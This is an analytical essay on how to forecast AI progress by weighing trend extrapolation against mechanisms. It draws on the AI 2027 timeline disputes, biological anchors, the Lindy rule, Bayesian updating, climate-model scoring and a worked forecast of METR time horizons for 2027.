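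In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the data could not support the accelerating curve. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past closely, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months of work.

The critique also ran the model backwards to check the research speed-up. The model implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI assistants had sped up progress by only 3% to 30%.

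A more elaborate version of the model began with a logistic curve for an AI research benchmark. The forecasters had assumed the curve's ceiling, and when titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already nearly reached it. But the simulation used the forecasters' own dates for when AI would master the benchmark, not the fitted curve. They said the curve had informed those dates.

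In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and that a programming error had distorted the research speed-up. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Correcting those mistakes pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. With other corrections and improvements included, Lifland's median in the simpler version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

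They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it even more weight. Their first reason was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Their second was that very long tasks all depend on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that masters those skills for one-year tasks should soon manage two-year tasks.

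Cotra gives a related reason. A one-hour task is hard to divide, but a project that takes a year usually consists of many shorter tasks. An AI that could reliably do two weeks of work might therefore complete much longer projects by splitting them up. Titotal doubted that long tasks would be easier for AI, because people have written far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

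These arguments are about tasks that take months or years, but the data available in 2025 covered tasks that take seconds to hours. So titotal was right that the data could not justify the curve. The data could not justify steady doubling for such long tasks either, so the forecasters had to rely on some view of the mechanism whichever curve they chose.

Their dates have continued to move in both directions:

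| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 (Lifland's median, simpler version) |
| Later in 2025 | Superhuman coder | November 2029, after corrections |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The dates are not directly comparable because they refer to different milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher is one it would rather keep than its human research staff.

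*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to faster growth in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, a number that could not be derived from the trend data.

By August, the forecasters saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how quickly u − 1 doubles, where u is the speed-up. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and u − 1 doubles every six months, the speed-up after two years is 1 + 0.5 × 16, or ninefold. This is still trend extrapolation, but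 the speed-up is much closer than the time horizon to the mechanism that the forecast depends on.

The scenario's record is mixed so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, which later data raised to about 75%. Yet by November, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. The expected mechanism may therefore have arrived early even though the headline quantities were behind schedule. The opposite happened with chips, where the headline quantity stayed close to schedule and EUV was late.

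### Biological anchors

The most mechanism-heavy AI forecast is probably the "biological anchors" report that Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The calculation had four steps:

1. **Requirement.** Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. The lowest was the number a human brain performs by adulthood, about 10²⁴. The highest was the number performed by all nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹.
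2. **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years.
3. **Prices.** The cost of computing would halve about every two and a half years.
4. **Spending.** The largest training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached about 1% of US economic output.

Combining these estimates gave a median date of about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate research would be enough and might need less training.

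The requirements range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹. If both halving times are two and a half years and spending doubles every two years, the amount of training developers can afford grows about 2.5-fold a year. Crossing that range would then take 43 years, even without the limit on spending. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, close to several recent estimates, it would take 23 years. The report's date therefore depended as much on ordinary trends as on biology.

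In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to any use of the brain to forecast AI. He argued that brains and computers use operations so differently that knowing how many a brain needs tells us little about how many a computer needs. The computer's requirement depends on its algorithm, he said, and nobody could know how efficient a future algorithm would be. He cited Moravec's forecasts from the 1980s as an earlier failure of the same method.

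Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the report was more useful for setting rough bounds than for predicting a year. If even a very inefficient method would become affordable this century, someone who expects transformative AI to take much longer has to explain why.

Results at the low end of the range have since supported Yudkowsky's objection. Erdil notes that the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations around 2023 without producing human-level AI, and concludes that algorithms were still inferior to the brain's. But he thinks biology can still provide a bound on the computing needed to find good enough algorithms. He puts that amount between what researchers have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a limit based on evolution, and treats every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. If researchers' total use grows 1,000-fold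 by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the chance should be significantly higher because companies can make up for worse algorithms with more computing. The bound is useful for rejecting a probability of zero, but much less useful for choosing between 10% and 50%.

Forecasts of transformative AI remain uncertain even when they don't rely on biology. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" model resembles Cotra's but estimates the computing requirement from scaling laws. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran it with inputs from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, which were based on past trends, 2052 with inputs from the tournament's experts, and 2065 with inputs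 from its superforecasters. The biggest source of disagreement was how fast spending would grow.

### Which limits gave useful warnings

The arguments in that tournament show how a budget limit can both help and mislead forecasters. One team noted that if an earlier trend in training costs continued, a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could budget. The team was right to reject that extrapolation, because no company spent close to that much on a run.

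But the tournament's forecasters went much too far in the other direction. The superforecasters' range for growth in spending on the largest run was 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91%. The superforecasters' median forecast for the largest run's cost in 2024 was $35 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

Forecasters in the tournament expected low spending because training costs had stayed near $10 million for a few years, technology companies were cutting back, and very large models seemed likely to run out of text. These were real obstacles in 2022, but companies could overcome them. Investors provided more money once AI products became popular, and researchers found new ways to produce training data. The $200 billion limit was different because no company could have raised that much for one training run in time.

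Physical limits need the same scrutiny. The optical engineers of 1977 used a correct formula but assumed limits on lenses and focus that better factories later removed. Better manufacturing could not remove the leakage that kept processor voltages from falling further, so processor designers had good reason to expect clock speeds to stall, even though the number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

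Budget limits similarly suggest when growth in AI computing will slow. Anthropic's computing costs are running at about $40 billion a year and quadrupling annually. At that rate, they would reach $2.6 trillion a year in three years and more than $10 trillion in four, about a third of US economic output. Unless AI itself greatly enlarges the economy, that growth has to slow by about 2030. Progress in capabilities would slow at the same time only if it depended on ever more computing, but Anthropic attributes most of its recent progress to better algorithms.

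## How should a forecaster combine a trend with a mechanism?

Spending on AI computing will probably have to slow by about 2030, but nobody knows whether capabilities will slow with it. A forecaster in this position has a trend and a partial account of what drives it. One way to combine them is to:

1. Estimate the chance that the trend continues from its age alone.
2. Estimate what happens if the main mechanism works and if it fails.
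3. Decide how much weight each estimate deserves.
4. Record the forecasts of the quantity and the mechanism separately, then score them separately.

### A default based on the trend's age

For trends that nobody fully understands, Scott Alexander, who wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, recommends the *Lindy rule*. A trend that has lasted T years continues for at least another t years with probability

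T / (T + t).

If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, which gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two years and an even chance of lasting another seven.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula by assuming that we observe a process at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A process that has lasted T years will last at least t more if that fraction is no more than T/(T + t), and the probability of this is T/(T + t).

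Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives another derivation. Suppose a trend has a constant yearly risk of ending, but we don't know how large the risk is. If every value from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely, the average chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which approaches 1/(Kt) as t grows. Dividing S(T + t) by S(T) gives roughly T/(T + t). The trend itself doesn't become any sturdier with age. We only become more confident that its risk was low from the start.

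Gott tested his argument on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% range. But that range is wide, from 1/39 of a play's current age to 39 times that age. For a trend that has lasted seven years, it is about nine weeks to 273 years.

The rule can also be right on average but useless in particular cases. Ord shows that if we predicted, in each year of everyone's life, that they would live as long again, half of the predictions would be too high and half too low. But we would be predicting that a 10-year-old will die at 20 and a 90-year-old will reach 180. Ord warns that Gott's version depends on "knowing exactly nothing" else about the process.

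The answer depends heavily on the start date, as the table shows. Alexander admits that 2019 is fairly arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists earlier and later breakthroughs, including modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017.

| Start of the trend | Age in December 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
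|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's main date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, April 2024 | 2.7 years | 43% |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, February 2026 | 0.8 years | 71% |

The earlier dates suit a forecast that AI will keep improving at some reasonable speed, while the later ones suit a forecast that it will do so at the current speed. Alexander's wording favours a later date, because he counts from the last time the trend changed shape.

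People also notice trends only after they have lasted a while. Gott's argument works only if the forecaster asks about the trend at a random moment among all the times when someone might have asked. If nobody would have asked during its first three years, only four of the seven years count. The chance that the trend lasts another two years then falls to 4/6, so the chance that it ends sooner rises from 22% to 33%.

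To see whether the rule separates trends that last from those that stop, we can apply it to four earlier cases.

| Trend and forecast date | Age | Years ahead | Chance of continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, 1965 | 6 years | 10 | 38% | Continued |
| Air speed, 1965 | 26 years | 11 | 70% | Stopped |
| Clock speed, 2001 | 11 years | 12 | 48% | Stopped |
| Half-pitch, 2001 | 40 years | 15 | 73% | Continued |

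The average probability is 57%, and half of the trends continued, but four hand-picked cases can't show that the rule is well calibrated. The cases do show that the rule distinguishes little between trends. It gave air speed almost as high a probability of continuing as half-pitch, and the trend with the lowest probability continued.

### Updating when a mechanism fails

Suppose the technology behind a trend fails. The trend may still continue if other routes can replace it. Let c be the forecaster's credence that they can, a the chance that the trend continues if they can, and b the chance that it continues if they can't. Then

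P(continues) = c × a + (1 − c) × b.

With c = 60%, a = 80% and b = 10%, this gives

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%.

If the trend does continue, the forecaster should become more confident that the technology was replaceable:

new credence = (0.6 × 0.8) / 0.52 ≈ 92%.

If a second technology fails in the same way, the trend has about a 75% chance of continuing (0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.1). If the trend had stopped after the first failure, the forecaster's credence in replaceability would have fallen to 25%.

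| c | a | b | Survives first failure | New credence | Survives second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% | 92% | 75% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% | 77% | 64% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 73% | 99% | 79% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 34% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 64% | 75% | 70% |

Forecasters who start with very different credences soon converge. Credences that start at 30% and 90% are 42 points apart after the first failure but only 15 points apart after the second. Forecasters who use different values for a continue to disagree, because no number of survivals can raise the probability above a. In the last row, the trend would often have continued for a while without a replacement, so its survival is weaker evidence of one.

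This calculation would have worked fairly well in chip printing. A forecaster starting with the values in the top row would have given the half-pitch trend a 52% chance of continuing when X-rays failed and a 75% chance when 157-nanometre light failed, and it continued both times. But better optical printing kept the trend going in both cases, so the second survival was not a fully independent test.

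The air speed record shows how the calculation can mislead. By the 1960s the record had kept rising through at least two changes of engine, which would have raised the calculated chance of it surviving another to 79%. But engineers had relied on someone paying for new engines, and demand for faster aircraft was disappearing, so a forecaster should have lowered *a*.

The calculation may also leave out the true explanation. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that Bayesian updating works only if the forecaster has thought of the right hypothesis, and suggests that AI forecasters often haven't. The formula above, for example, allows a trend to continue or stop but not to speed up. Someone who applied it to OpenAI's pretraining in 2025 would have given no probability to the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026.

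### What should shift the weight

The age of a trend deserves more weight in short forecasts than in long ones. By the Lindy rule, a seven-year trend has an 88% chance of lasting one more year but only a 41% chance of lasting ten. Forecast errors also grow the further ahead one forecasts, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs. A forecaster therefore has more to gain from studying the mechanism when forecasting ten years ahead than when forecasting one.

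A trend is also more likely to continue if several independent routes could sustain it, because one of them may work even if the expected one fails. But forecasters can easily count the same route twice. For example, they might treat compute and algorithms as separate sources of AI progress, even though Davidson notes that many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. A shortage of chips could therefore slow both.

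A known limit matters if the trend will reach it within the forecast period. A forecaster can mostly ignore the limit on AI companies' computing budgets over six months, but not over five years. The limit also has to be real, unlike the one optical engineers calculated in 1977.

The trend deserves less weight if its measure no longer tracks what the forecaster cares about. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can properly say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. For example, a tenfold rise in time horizon was easier to achieve from 3 minutes than from 30.

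Direct tests of useful work can help forecasters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capability index. So an accurate forecast of the index could still mislead an employer about how useful a model would be at work.

### The strongest arguments on each side

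Forecasters can identify a real mechanism and still misjudge how much it matters. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025. Companies did greatly expand RL, which might have raised time horizons to eight hours by August, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. Using the trend helps correct this kind of mistake because it already includes the combined effect of everything driving it, even causes that nobody has identified.

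Extrapolation also beat experts' cost forecasts for most of the energy technologies that Meng and colleagues studied. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten cites the good record of trend-following for Moore's law, US economic output and solar power. Famous successes are a poor sample of trend forecasts, but mechanism-based forecasts have no better record. The disputes over *AI 2027* and biological anchors showed how much such forecasts can depend on a few uncertain inputs.

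The best argument for studying mechanisms is that a trend line can't show what will happen if someone changes the conditions. In November 2026, for example, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. To judge whether this would slow AI progress, a forecaster has to know what else drives that progress. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss leaves out everything models learn from RL. Lorica explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that companies might respond to a limit by relying more on RL or by using the time to find better training methods. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were almost equal, shows how much companies could gain this way.

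Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it, and he offers the Lindy rule for cases where we can't. He also thinks anyone who predicts that AI will level off before some alarming point should present a model or explain why they reject the rule. That is reasonable for the next year or two. But the rule gives a seven-year trend less than an even chance of lasting another decade, so anyone who confidently predicts ten more years of progress should also explain why.

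Forecasters should usually give more weight to the trend when the forecast is short and conditions are stable, and more weight to the mechanism when the forecast is long or concerns the effects of a new policy.

### Scoring the parts separately

Climate researchers have a good method for separating a forecast's result from its reasoning. The economist McKitrick (2020) explains that a projection of global warming combines the expected change in *forcing*, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, with how strongly temperature responds to it.

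Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, applied this to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the projected warming with the warming that followed. Then they calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

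Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. Comparing the predicted response with the observed one corrects for wrong guesses about future emissions, which depend more on economics and politics than on climate physics.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed temperatures, and 14 were after the correction. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The table shows four of these scores.

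| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on response to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Hansen's Scenario B, which he considered the most plausible of his three, projected about 54% too much warming. But forcing rose 27% faster in the scenario than in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the margin of error, so the physics was more accurate than the 54% error suggests.

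The two projections from 1970 got the temperature nearly right because their errors cancelled out. They left out the heat that oceans slowly absorb and treated the atmosphere as adjusting instantly, which made the response too strong. They also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Checking only the temperature would not have revealed that the physics was wrong.

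RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, concluded that climate models are getting things right "for mostly the right reasons". The study supports this for most of the models, but the rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections overstates the effect of correcting for forcing, since the average skill score was 0.69 both before and after. Uncertainty in estimates of past forcing also makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

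An AI forecaster could publish separate predictions for the growth in compute and the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose someone predicts that compute will grow 16-fold in two years and that each tenfold increase will add 10 points to a capability index, for a total gain of 12 points. Compute actually grows fourfold, and the index gains 20 points. The forecaster overestimated the growth in compute but underestimated the gain per tenfold increase by a factor of more than three. The forecaster has to publish both predictions in advance, since otherwise it would be easy to blame any miss on compute.

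Some mechanisms can't be expressed as a single number, but forecasters can still give probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Here are invented probabilities for someone who believed the 2001 chip roadmap:

| Claim about 2016 | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
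|---|---|---|---|
| Memory half-pitch reaches 22 nanometres | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Manufacturers have to abandon optical printing | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Half-pitch reaches 22 nanometres even if they keep optical printing | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

Looking only at the good score for half-pitch would have hidden two serious mistakes. The third claim is especially useful because it tests whether the mechanism was required.

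A worse forecaster can get a better score on a single trend. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that predicting no change works well until something changes. Suppose a trend has a 10% chance of ending each year and ends in the tenth. After nine years, someone who was always certain it would continue has a total squared-error penalty of 0, while someone who always said 90% has a penalty of 0.09. In the tenth year, their totals rise to 1.00 and 0.90. To find out who is better before a trend ends, we would have to compare them on many trends, including some that have already ended.

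### An example: time horizons in 2027

By Faisal's figures, METR's time horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach about 400 hours by November 2027. At METR's original pace, doubling every seven months, it would reach about 130 hours. Reaching 200 hours by then requires a doubling time of about 5.2 months or less. What is the chance that it reaches at least 200?

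**The default.** Epoch AI dates the last clear change in this trend to October 2024, about 2.1 years before the November figure. By the Lindy rule, the chance of another year without a change is

2.1 / 3.1 ≈ 68%.

A change could also be a speed-up, which would make 200 hours easier to reach. If half of the possible changes are speed-ups, this adds 16 points, for a total of 84%. That assumption is cautious, because recent changes have all been speed-ups. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and it is now about 110. In January 2026 Cotra gave only a 20% chance that the time horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year, and models had roughly reached that by November.

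*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow once RL could no longer expand faster than companies' compute budgets. A forecaster might assume a 50% chance that RL reaches this point by November 2027, and a 90% chance of a 200-hour time horizon if it doesn't. If RL does reach this point, getting to 200 hours would require another source of growth.

Capabilities kept rising when OpenAI's pretraining stalled between 2023 and 2025, and the earlier calculation would raise credence in replaceability from 60% to 92%. But OpenAI may have neglected pretraining because reasoning offered quicker gains, so this was not a clear case of a mechanism failing. The remaining routes may also depend on the same supply of chips. With a credence of 80% instead, the chance of reaching 200 hours after RL slows is

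0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66%.

Averaging this with the 90% for the other case gives 78%.

The 80% is debatable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI-assisted research might take over from RL. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the speed-up METR attributes mostly to AI began around October 2025, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

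In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. Anthropic may have got the same boost from reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later. If so, both companies depend on a source of progress that could run out, and there is less evidence that AI-assisted research can replace it.

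**The combined forecast.** One year is a short horizon, several routes remain open and no known limit rules out 200 hours, so the default gets two thirds of the weight:

2/3 × 84% + 1/3 × 78% = 82%.

The dispute over AI-assisted research barely affects the combined forecast, which would be about 80% with a 60% credence in replaceability and about 84% with a 95% credence. The start date of the current pace matters more. If it was October 2025, the default falls to about 76% and the combined forecast to about 77%.

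The same method is much less useful for 2031. The chance that the pace stays unchanged for five years is only 30%, and spending will probably have to slow before then. If the pace did continue, the horizon would reach 4 million hours, or about 2,000 years of full-time work, which nobody could measure in the usual way. A forecast that far ahead needs a different measure and should depend mainly on the mechanism.

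Even for 2027, the forecast covers only tasks like those METR uses. Faisal reports that no model met the required standard on work that calls for judgement. An employer deciding whether AI can replace a manager should therefore give this trend much less than two thirds of the weight.

Applying the same weights whether or not RL slows gives a set of forecasts that someone can score later:

| Claim about November 2027 | Probability |
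|---|---|
| The time horizon is at least five times as long as in November 2026 | 82% |
| RL can no longer expand faster than companies' total compute | 50% |
| The horizon grows at least fivefold if RL has reached that point | 78% |
| The horizon grows at least fivefold if it hasn't | 86% |

The table uses fivefold growth instead of 200 hours because, as ErnestScribbler found, growth is easier to measure reliably than the horizon itself. The claim about RL will be harder to score, since companies seldom publish how they divide their compute. If they still don't publish this in 2027, the forecaster should leave that claim unscored. Inferring from slower growth in time horizons that RL slowed would count the same evidence twice.
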